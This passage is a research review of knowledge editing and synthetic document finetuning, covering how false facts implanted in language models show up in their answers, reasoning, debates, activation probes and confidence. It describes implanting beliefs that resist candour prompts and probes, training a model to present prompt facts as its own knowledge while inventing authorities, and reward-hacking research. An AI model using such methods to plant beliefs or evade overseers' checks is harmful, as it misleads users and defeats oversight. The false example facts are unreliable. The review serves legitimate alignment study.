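Liu and colleagues found much the same with the word "not". They used AlphaEdit to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then had the model complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On CounterFact facts like this one, Llama gave the new answer 73.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% without the "not". They also tried putting the "not" in the edit, so that the model was edited to learn "is not English". When asked afterwards what the language is, the model gave the denied answer 83.0% of the time.

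Liu and colleagues give no negation scores for the unedited model, which may handle "not" badly too. The failure is also less general than they suggest, because on the Wiki-Counterfact dataset the model gave the new answer after "not" only 4.2% of the time. Still, their results weaken the evidence from sentence completions. If an edited model completes "I remember that the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", the tower's name alone may have triggered the answer. Multiple-choice and true-or-false tests are less prone to this problem, because the model replies with a letter or a verdict rather than the word that the edit promoted.

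Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem with an addition to ROME and MEMIT called Learn the Inference. It searches for a value that makes the edited model's activations resemble those of an unedited model given the new fact in its prompt. With ROME, this cut the inserted answer's probability on questions like "When was Microsoft founded?" from 54.2% to 10.2%. But when Liu and colleagues added it to MEMIT on Llama, the share of new facts that the model called true fell on all four datasets, including from 64.6% to 54.4% on CounterFact. The addition may simply weaken the whole edit.

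### When a passage contradicts the edit

In use, a model often has a document in its prompt, such as a search result. Gu and colleagues therefore repeated the multiple-choice test with passages of about 60 words added to the prompt. The unedited model wrote the passages that supported the old answer. In the one for Aubert, it described 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope. Other passages supported the new answer, supported a third answer that was not among the options, or covered an unrelated topic. For 14 Irene, the third answer was the astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding.

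| % choosing the new answer | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| Passage for the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Passage for the new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Unrelated passage | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| Passage for a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

A passage for the new answer raised the unedited model to 88.5%, higher than any edit achieved without a passage. A passage for the old answer almost completely reversed AlphaEdit's effect, and the edited model then chose the new answer even less often than the unedited model. Gu and colleagues conclude that editing makes a model more sensitive to context, whether or not the edit has taken hold. The evidence for this is weak for RLEdit and UltraEdit, because part of their larger drop comes from starting higher, and they end up at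 about the same level as the unedited model.

Not every reversal is a failed self-report. The instruction tells the model to use the information it receives, so a model that follows the passage is doing as it was told. The same is true of the passages that support a third answer. When "uncertain" was an option, the edited models chose it much more often after reading text that contradicted both of the other options. Gu and colleagues call this "cognitive deadlock", but "uncertain" is also a sensible reply to such text.

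The unrelated passages are more informative, because they give no reason to change an answer. Adding one, such as a paragraph about a country house in the Scottish Borders, nearly halved how often the unedited model chose the new answer, from 33.7% to 17.6%. The model edited with AlphaEdit dropped by only ten points. This suggests that its new answers are fairly stable against distraction and change mainly when the text it is given contradicts them.

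### Where the old answer comes from

If an edit had erased the old answer, text placed before the prompt could bring it back only by stating it. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside edited models when the old answer returns. They use the term "superficial editing" for edits that work on ordinary prompts but fail when certain text comes first. For example, suppose a model has been edited to say that Donald Trump, not Joe Biden, is the US president. The researchers put one of three things before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary about Biden, his name repeated several times, or the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

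After being edited with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to every plain prompt in these tests. It gave the old answer 72.5% of the time when the Wikipedia summary came before the prompt, 68.2% with the repeated name, and 34.5% with the question. These rates don't show how common such reversals are, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or an older method had already reverted. But they didn't use AlphaEdit to select the cases, so its failures show that the reversals aren't limited to the methods used for selection.

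To find the cause, the researchers ran each edited model with and without the added text, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying had an effect in two places. It made the new answer less likely when done at the last token of the subject's name in the earlier layers, and it made the old answer more likely than the new one when done at the last token of the prompt in the later layers.

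The researchers then used a technique called the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the network into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. At the subject's name, the added text held back the new answer, mostly in layers 5 to 15. The old answer still ranked below the new one there, so it had to enter somewhere else. It came in through a few attention heads in the later layers. (An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel.)

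In Llama edited with ROME, switching off the heads that most strongly promoted the old answer lowered its probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. This confirmed that these heads contribute to the old answer, but they are only part of the cause, since the old answer was still more likely than the new one. Xie and colleagues also split each head's output matrix into separate directions and removed the 10% of directions that contributed most to the old answer. This had a smaller effect, lowering the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6%.

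They conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. If so, a locate-and-edit method that changes only feed-forward layers leaves a second copy of the fact untouched, much as Hase and colleagues suspected. A simpler possibility is that the heads copy "Biden" from the added text, which usually contains the old answer. Adding text about a third politician would help test this, since a head that only copies should promote that name just as strongly.

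The same question applies to the multiple-choice test, which lists both the old and new answers as options. Copying from the prompt alone wouldn't favour either. But if some attention heads still link the old answer to the subject, its presence in the prompt may be enough to make the model choose it.

### Editing the same fact again

Facts change more than once, so an edited model may need another edit. Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times with each method. The first round inserted the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones (Harding instead of Hind), and the third restored the correct ones. After each round, they measured how often the model chose the answer from the latest edit.

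| % choosing the latest answer | Round 1 (correct) | Round 2 (false) | Round 3 (correct again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

The second round is hard to interpret because the unedited model may be less likely to choose a false answer than a correct one, and there is no figure for how often it would choose the false one. The first and third rounds can be compared because they teach the same answers. With AlphaEdit, the model scored 22.6 points lower after the third round than after the first. With RLEdit, it ended up less likely to choose the correct answer than the unedited model.

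Gu and colleagues explain this by residues, traces of earlier edits that remain in the weights and conflict with later ones. They infer these residues from the model's choices and did not measure them in the weights. By the third round the model had also been through 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and the damage from that many edits could lower the score even if the answers didn't conflict. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's standard scores stayed stable up to 3,000 successive edits, which counts against damage as the cause, but those scores don't test what a model chooses when shown both answers. Applying the 2,000 extra edits to unrelated facts, then repeating the multiple-choice test on the original 1,000, would separate the two effects.

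## Does the model reason from an implanted fact and defend it?

An edited model can give the new answer, and even choose it over the old one, without connecting it to related facts. Someone who really believed that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome would plan a visit to it around Rome, could say something about how it came to be there, and wouldn't drop the belief the first time a friend doubted it. A model's account of a fact is similarly consistent if its conclusions and explanations fit the fact and it doesn't abandon the fact under pressure alone.

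### Questions that use the fact as a step

In 2023, researchers began to test systematically what edited models conclude from an implanted fact. In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked edited models multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts. For example, if an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister.

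The researchers built chains of two to four facts and kept only those in which GPT-J could recall every fact. They then replaced one or more facts in each chain with false ones. They worded each multi-hop question in three ways and counted it as a success if the model answered any of the three correctly.

| GPT-J, % | Recalls the new facts | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the multi-hop question | Answers it when reasoning step by step |
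|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After ROME edits, the model recalled every link in 84.6% of the chains of facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that required combining the links. Editing may not account for the whole drop from the unedited model's accuracy. Text about a British prime minister often mentions his wife, so the unedited model could have learned some of the combined answers directly. It would have had no such text to learn from for one of the edited chains, in which James Watt created the film robot WALL-E and his employer, the University of Glasgow, has its headquarters in Beijing.

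Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled ROME's score but made no difference to the unedited model. This suggests the problem is that ROME ties a new fact to its subject's name, which a multi-hop question may never mention. The WALL-E question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered. The edit to the University of Glasgow can probably take effect only if the model writes out the university's name before answering.

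Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, widened the test to other kinds of consequence. They define an edit's ripple effects as the facts that a model must add, change or delete to fit the edit. One edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and include Carminowe when asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still list Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, and name the same mother for him as before.

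Three editing methods, tested on five models with 5,000 edits, did poorly on most of these criteria. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without editing the weights, worked best.

AlphaEdit is newer and protects other facts better, but its design does nothing to help a new fact spread to related ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, to implant more complicated falsehoods. One was that Kansas voters approved an amendment in 2022 that removed abortion protections from the state constitution, when they actually rejected it. The researchers split each story into single-sentence claims and edited all of them into the model. The model often picked up one detail or consequence but not a coherent story, and adding more rewordings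 of each claim did not reliably help.

The format of the edits explains part of this failure. AlphaEdit takes a subject's key from the activations at the subject's last token, which also carry information about the preceding words. A sentence long enough to make sense on its own therefore gives a noisy key, while a short one, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", doesn't specify which amendment passed.

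### Which other beliefs should change?

Giving Prince a new sibling is an easy case, because logic settles most of what follows. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that for many edits nobody has defined what should follow. They object to how researchers have borrowed from the philosophy of belief revision, which studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs after learning something new. One of the twelve open problems they list is that researchers want to be able to make any edit, although some edits have many unknown consequences.

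An edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome" doesn't specify how the tower came to be in Rome. If somebody moved it there last year, old photographs of Paris are still accurate. If Gustave Eiffel's company built it there, Paris never had the tower, and the city's 1889 world's fair needed another centrepiece. So there is no right answer to whether Paris ever had an iron tower. Other claims are too vague to have clear consequences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives the example, used in earlier editing research, that half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck".

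This objection also applies to the multi-hop questions. The expected answer to the WALL-E chain depends on the model still believing that James Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. But Watt died in 1819, so a model could reasonably conclude that a different James Watt made the film. The benchmark can therefore mark some sensible revisions as wrong, though this is unlikely to explain a fall from 40.5% to 7.4%.

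### Implanting a whole world

Slocum and colleagues deal with the problem by deciding in advance what would follow from each false fact. For each one they write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, including background, evidence and implications. If the fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, they can specify in the description whether a year on Earth still has the same length.

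They then use synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to train the model on that world. A second language model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises them once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs around $80 per fact. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts and use LoRA to finetune Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

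They also put a fixed tag in front of every synthetic document but did not train the model to produce it. The model can then associate the constant talk of cake or gravity with the tag. Without the tag and the web texts, the finetuned model was much more likely to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them, going down to simple paraphrases of the universe context. More varied documents helped a great deal on questions that required reasoning from the fact, but had little effect on direct questions about it. A model's content reports can therefore match an implanted fact that has little influence on the rest of its answers.

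The main experiments used 24 false facts, which the researchers grouped by how plausible they were to begin with.

| Class | Number | Example | What the unedited model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing about the event, which came after its training data ended |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved the 2022 amendment | The real event, though the false version is conceivable |
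| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history that plainly contradicts it |

Plausibility predicted much of SDF's success. For most tests, the probability that the unedited model gave to the false answers explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between facts. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

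For comparison, the researchers implanted the same facts with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, all meant to be as convincing as possible, and they used the one that worked best.

### Conclusions and explanations

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge. Their first group of tests never mentions the fact directly. In the case of the false claim that bakers use ovens at 450°F for cakes instead of 350°F, the tests were:

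- **Downstream tasks**: write the code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications**: describe the temperature-related safety rules of a commercial bakery.
- **Fermi estimates**: make a rough calculation of a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long ovens last.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers left out answers that fitted both. Prompting and SDF each led the model to use the implanted facts in most of these tests, though both worked less well for egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF also worked in languages missing from the synthetic documents. The models gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

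Facts from after the knowledge cutoff are less informative here. The real events were surprising, so even the unedited model often preferred the false versions. When asked directly about these events, the unedited model declined to answer half the time, on the grounds that they came after its cutoff. After SDF it still did so 20% of the time, although it now had an answer, so its reports of its own knowledge only partly followed the edit.

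One of the subtle implanted facts holds that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, the SDF model explained the demand for them by citing brain scans of traders and a Swiss hedge fund's 23% gain in accuracy. Both details came from the universe context. The model edited with AlphaEdit didn't mention the Fibonacci effect.

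Such explanations fit the implanted fact well, but they only partly explain why the model believes it. The model did learn the fact from documents that describe those brain scans. Its explanation omits that the scans never took place and that researchers generated the documents to make it believe they had. An explanation can therefore change to match the new fact without reporting where the fact came from.

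### Asking the model what it really believes

In the tests of reasoning, a persuasive prompt did about as well as 40,000 documents. The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the model.

In the most direct challenge, a system prompt told the model that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense, according to "what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This lowered belief in facts implanted by SDF only slightly, but sharply lowered belief in facts that came from a prompt.

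In the Kansas example, the SDF model's reply was that "according to verified information" the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model gave the real result, that voters had defeated it. The model edited with AlphaEdit also gave the real result, and its reply included the claim that it was "not bound by any finetuning". The edit may simply not have worked.

Slocum and colleagues varied how much they told the model about its situation in the prompt. In the mildest version, they only advised it to scrutinise its knowledge. In a stronger one, they added that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief, and in the strongest they told it about the finetuning. After synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the model's belief in the implanted fact fell slightly as they disclosed more.

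In the critique task, the model first gives an answer that agrees with the implanted fact. The user then says that a different model with some false beliefs wrote the answer, and asks exactly what is false in it and what the right answer is. For Kansas, the SDF model made a muddled point about whether the state's six-week abortion ban was still blocked, and concluded that the amendment had passed. The prompted model found the error at once and added that 59% had voted against it. Critique worked much better on egregious facts, which SDF models often recognised as false. In some cases it also worked better when the user attributed the answer to another model than when the user attributed it to the model itself.

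In a four-turn debate, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions in the model's story and tried to change its mind. SDF models usually kept their position, except on some egregious facts, and some tried to persuade Claude with details from the universe context. Prompted models often conceded. In the Kansas debate, the prompted model finally apologised for a narrative that didn't make sense, while the SDF model praised Claude's analysis but kept insisting that the amendment had passed.

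The opponent in that debate mostly argued that so narrow a majority could not have had such immediate legal effects. This argument is weak, and a model with a true belief ought to resist it too. But belief in the implanted fact dropped substantially when the researchers presented stronger evidence, by making it look as if a web search had returned the true version of events.

But a search result supporting the false version had a similar effect on the unedited model, which had started with the true belief. Models therefore give up true beliefs after reading a contrary document too, so giving up a belief this way doesn't show that it was implanted.

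Four methods of making a model reason for longer also failed to consistently reduce its belief in implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues tested them on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, after implanting six facts in it. Its reasoning ran to as many as about 1,200 tokens, but it changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one case, it noted that the common advice for cakes is 350°F, compared that with the implanted 450°F, and settled on 450°F.

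All of this would mean less if the model were only acting a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises that possibility for SDF, and points out that checking whether the training worked is no easier than checking whether an ordinary model believes something. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against it:

- A model that they instructed to pretend a fact was true did well on direct questions, but its apparent belief fell when the prompt asked it to scrutinise its reasoning.
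- In scenarios where a false answer would do real harm, the pretending model gave up subtle and pre-cutoff falsehoods far more often than the SDF model did.
- When the researchers trained a model on chats that told it to pretend, and then removed the instruction, no belief remained.

Labelling the documents as false was much less effective at preventing belief. A notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, weakened belief only in the egregious facts. The model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them, but training on them still changed its answers.

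This makes asking a model to be candid a poor way for an overseer to detect an implanted fact. When the SDF model says that the Kansas amendment passed, its content report is accurate in that the model also reasons from that answer, so asking it to be candid gets the same report. Asking for candour works on the prompted model because the instruction leaves the original knowledge intact. As an implant gets deeper, the content report follows it more closely and asking for candour reveals less.

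### A law that the model both uses and rejects

A model can reason from an implanted fact but fail to defend it. After training on the inverse cube law, the model applied it to physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked the model to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly marked the law as false.

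A likely explanation is that the training added a new answer without removing the old one, and the wording of the request determines which one the model gives. Solving a physics problem requires a formula, and 40,000 documents have made the inverse cube formula the most likely one. A request to find a mistake implies that the text contains one, and the inverse cube law is an obvious candidate because it conflicts with so much else in the model's training. The Kansas result conflicts with only a few facts about one vote, so the model has less reason to identify it as the mistake.

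If that is right, the model has no single belief about gravity that a content report could match. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly suggests that whether a belief varies with context depends mostly on its subject and much less on how the model acquired it.

### Looking for disbelief in the activations

A model might also behave as if an implanted fact were true while its activations still represented it as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with two kinds of linear probe.

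The first was an ordinary truth probe. They trained it on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company. They then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. An implant counted as successful when the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Both prompting and SDF succeeded for most facts, but not for the most egregious ones.

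This probe can classify a fact as true even when the model doesn't hold it deeply. It did so for prompted facts, which the model abandoned when challenged. When the researchers added the warning about false finetuning, the probe's readings moved back towards the truth more for prompted facts than for SDF ones, so the probe did detect some of the difference.

In a second, stricter experiment, the researchers searched for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths, instead of applying a ready-made truth probe. They used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Without the true implants, a probe could have succeeded just by recognising material from synthetic documents.

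These adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the facts dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five plausible facts from before it. The misses after the cutoff are unsurprising, since the model had never learned what really happened and so knew nothing that contradicted the false version. The three earlier misses are more striking because the model had learned the truth before SDF replaced it.

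The probe detected more of the pre-cutoff falsehoods when the researchers left the true implants out of its training. SDF therefore leaves traces, but some come from the synthetic text and are unrelated to whether the implanted fact is false.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe can single out an implanted fact even if the model believes it. To see what an adversarial probe relied on, they broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. Some features responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may partly have been detecting that a fact was presented as surprising, which a model can register while still believing the fact.

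### Replications and larger models

In *Believe It or Not*, larger models believed implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones, across several model families from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. SDF also worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, though the researchers had to use synthetic chats instead of documents. They had developed the method on Llama 3.3 70B, which gave the strongest results among the open models. Gemma and Qwen models scored about 20% lower on some tests.

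*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) repeated many of the tests on Qwen3-8B, using 25 models that were each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. In one test, the user took the truth for granted, for example by asking about ferry routes around New York when the model had learned that the city lies in the Himalayas. In another, the user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained models kept their false beliefs more often than models that received the fact in a prompt.

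Sutradhar and Roger also searched for disbelief with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that converts activations from the middle layers into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model discussed a fact. In the original model, these words appeared much more often for false facts than for true ones. In an SDF model, they still appeared more often for false facts in general, but not for the one it had learned in training. This agrees with the result from the ordinary truth probe, and the method doesn't require training a classifier on labelled statements.

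Their main aim was to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. Before training, the model often went along with such a fact but nearly always named the prompt as the source. After training on documents about 10,000 facts, it treated new tagged facts as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. In some answers it invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated.

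The fact still came from the prompt, so the original model's explanation was accurate and the new model's was not. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, to further discourage the model from naming the prompt as its source. They caution that this could have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without changing how much it believed the fact. Training a model on what it says about its beliefs can make those statements less reliable evidence of them.

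SDF can also change beliefs that nobody meant to change. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained chat models on documents about an AI system's invented habits and then asked them whether unrelated things were real. Qwen3-14B's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%, and its probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%. The researchers found the same kind of damage in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, although they trained it only once.

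This is a larger failure of specificity than the spillover from a single ROME edit, and it makes a model's reports less reliable on topics far from the implanted fact. The model's answers and its activations both show a weaker boundary between real and invented things, but they differ on which side moved. In linear probes of Qwen3-14B's activations, the main change was that real things looked less real, while invented things looked hardly any more real.

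Two precautions reduced the damage. Placing a tag before each document roughly halved Qwen3-14B's belief in fictional and made-up things, on average across four invented habits. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag, so their models were probably less affected. Nutter and colleagues propose grafting, which trains the LoRA correction on the model as it was before it learned to follow instructions, then adds it to the finished chat model. For five false facts in Qwen3-14B, grafting produced slightly weaker beliefs than ordinary SDF (82% against 93%) but avoided 73% of the unwanted belief in made-up things.

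### A belief that does not steer later learning

An implanted belief can pass all the behavioural tests and still not have the effect a researcher wants. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) worked with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Earlier research had found that the bad behaviour can be confined to the task simply by telling the model in its prompt, during training, that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting.

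Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, and kept doing so under an adversarial system prompt, in self-critique and in debate. It also judged its own reward-hacking answers more leniently.

The researchers then trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. It became more misaligned elsewhere than models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The implanted belief therefore did not work like the prompt, which kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

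SDF did steer later learning when the documents created a new association. When a model was trained on documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists and then learned to reward hack, it also gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add an association but does not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. On that view, the model's approval of reward hacking was shallow, although every test of belief depth had suggested it was deep.

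The model may also have held the belief, but such beliefs may have little effect on what it learns from later training. Putting the same idea in the prompt during training did change the outcome, which counts against this explanation. But an instruction the model reads at every step may work differently from a belief stored in the weights. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of coding problems, and it implanted a value judgment, so its findings may not extend to plain facts such as the result of the Kansas vote.

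## Does the model's confidence change with the fact?

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may hold that answer firmly or barely prefer "Rome" to "Paris", and an accurate statement of its confidence would depend on which is true. Several teams have measured how firmly models hold their answers after an edit, but no published study appears to have asked an edited model how sure it is of the edited fact. Research on how unedited models come to state their confidence is the best guide to what an edited model would say.

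### Signals of confidence

A model assigns a *token probability* to each possible next token, whether or not anyone asks how confident it is. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". Researchers can also infer confidence from the model's behaviour, for instance from how much its answers vary across many attempts at the same question.

A model can be well calibrated by one of these signals and poorly calibrated by another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that users normally see only the text, so stated confidence matters more to them than token probability. Studies disagree about which of the two is better calibrated. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the result can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers.

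### Three measures, with an example

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction: Σ (n_b/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|, where n_b of the N answers fall in group b. Zero is perfect.
- **The signed miscalibration score (MCS)** keeps the direction: Σ (n_b/N) (conf(b) − acc(b)). A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.
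- **The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC)** ignores the size of the confidence values and uses only their order. The model answers its most confident question, then its two most confident, and so on, and the area is the average of the error rates along the way. It is low when the errors sit among the least confident answers.

Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 90%, 80%, 60% and 50%, and three of the answers are right. The two answers with the highest confidence go in one group, and the other two go in a second group.

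| | ECE | MCS | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer is the one at 50% | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| The wrong answer is the one at 90% | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.52 |

In the first row, the top group has an average confidence of 85% and is always right, while the bottom group has an average confidence of 55% and is right half the time. Confidence minus accuracy is therefore −15 points for the top group and +5 for the bottom group. In the second row, these gaps are +35 and −45 points. The error rates used to compute the AURC are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 in the first row and 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in the second.

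The signed score equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, here 70% minus 75%. Grouping doesn't change either number, so the score is the same in both rows.

### After an edit, accuracy rises more than probability

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, measured token probability before and after editing. They tested five base models and a chat-tuned version of each, all with 3 to 8 billion weights. They used three editing methods, ROME, MEND and IKE. MEND trains a small auxiliary network that turns a single correction into a weight change. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

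The researchers scored the unedited model on the old answers and the edited model on the new ones. For example, one edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria, so "Syria" counted as right for the edited model. They tested each model on the editing prompt and on a paraphrase, using facts from two datasets, ZsRE and WikiData-counterfact.

The table shows ROME's results on WikiData-counterfact paraphrases before and after editing. The average probability is the sum of the reported accuracy and signed score.

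| Model | Accuracy, % | Average probability, % | Signed score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18.4 → 52.9 | 15.2 → 42.5 | −3.2 → −10.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 21.6 → 40.3 | 32.0 → 43.3 | +10.4 → +3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.0 → 69.0 | 12.7 → 54.7 | −12.3 → −14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.5 → 64.2 | 24.3 → 55.6 | +3.8 → −8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.5 → 67.3 | 9.4 → 51.6 | −3.1 → −15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16.4 → 65.2 | 14.8 → 52.6 | −1.6 → −12.6 |
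| Mistral-7B | 17.8 → 37.9 | 16.3 → 35.8 | −1.5 → −2.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.6 → 43.9 | 25.9 → 43.4 | +5.3 → −0.5 |

Probability rose in every model, but accuracy rose more, so every signed score fell. The score also fell in the two Qwen models, which are not in the table. The change in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B was small enough to be due to chance. On the editing prompt itself, the score fell in six models and rose in four.

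MEND's edits, by contrast, often failed. On the same paraphrases, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave MEND's new answer only 32.9% of the time, with an average probability of 52.3%. So a failed edit can leave a model overconfident.

The chat-tuned models ended closer to zero than their base versions in all five pairs. Hasegawa and colleagues attribute this to two opposite effects cancelling out, since training on human preferences tends to make models overconfident. But that training did not prevent the shift, as three of the four chat models in the table fell at least as far as their base versions, and most simply started higher.

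The baseline weakens this comparison, because the unedited models got very little right and a model that gets nothing right can't be underconfident. On ZsRE their accuracy was 13% or less, and both Qwen models scored zero on both datasets. Some of the shift may come from comparing questions a model mostly gets wrong with questions it mostly gets right. A fairer comparison for Llama-3-8B after ROME would use unedited facts that the model answers correctly about 69% of the time.

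Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that edited models are underconfident because an editing method only needs to make the new answer clearly more probable than the others, not raise its probability until it matches accuracy. Two of their results fit this explanation poorly. After ROME edits, Llama-3-8B assigned the new answer an average probability of 94.1% on the editing prompt, far more than it needed to be the most likely answer. IKE, which runs no search that could stop early, also lowered the signed score on WikiData-counterfact paraphrases in nine of the ten models. A simpler explanation is that the new answer becomes less probable when the wording changes, but often remains the most likely one. The researchers call for a more mathematical explanation.

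Later edits can weaken an earlier one further. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) taught a 3-billion-weight Llama model unusual household facts, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws, and measured the token probability of each of five multiple-choice options. A single edit with AlphaEdit moved most of the probability to the new answer and left some on the old one. As they made more unrelated edits, up to 200, the new answer's probability gradually declined, though not enough to overturn the edit.

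These results show that token probability changes. A confidence report should describe that probability, so stated confidence should change with it. Because the results concern the probability itself, none of them shows a self-report failing.

### Less consistent answers

The probability from a single prompt can fail to reveal a weakness that appears across many prompts. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) found that token probabilities from one wording were mostly overconfident in unedited models, and that averaging over five wordings gave the best-calibrated estimates. For Llama-3.2-3B, averaging cut the calibration error from 0.129 to 0.039, measured with a version of expected calibration error (ECE) in which every group holds the same number of answers.

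In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much edited models' sampled answers vary, rather than token probability or stated confidence. For each fact, they wrote several paraphrases and sampled several answers to each. They then averaged how much the answers to one wording differ and how much their meaning changes between wordings. They compare this to a polygraph test, which looks for inconsistency across equivalent questions.

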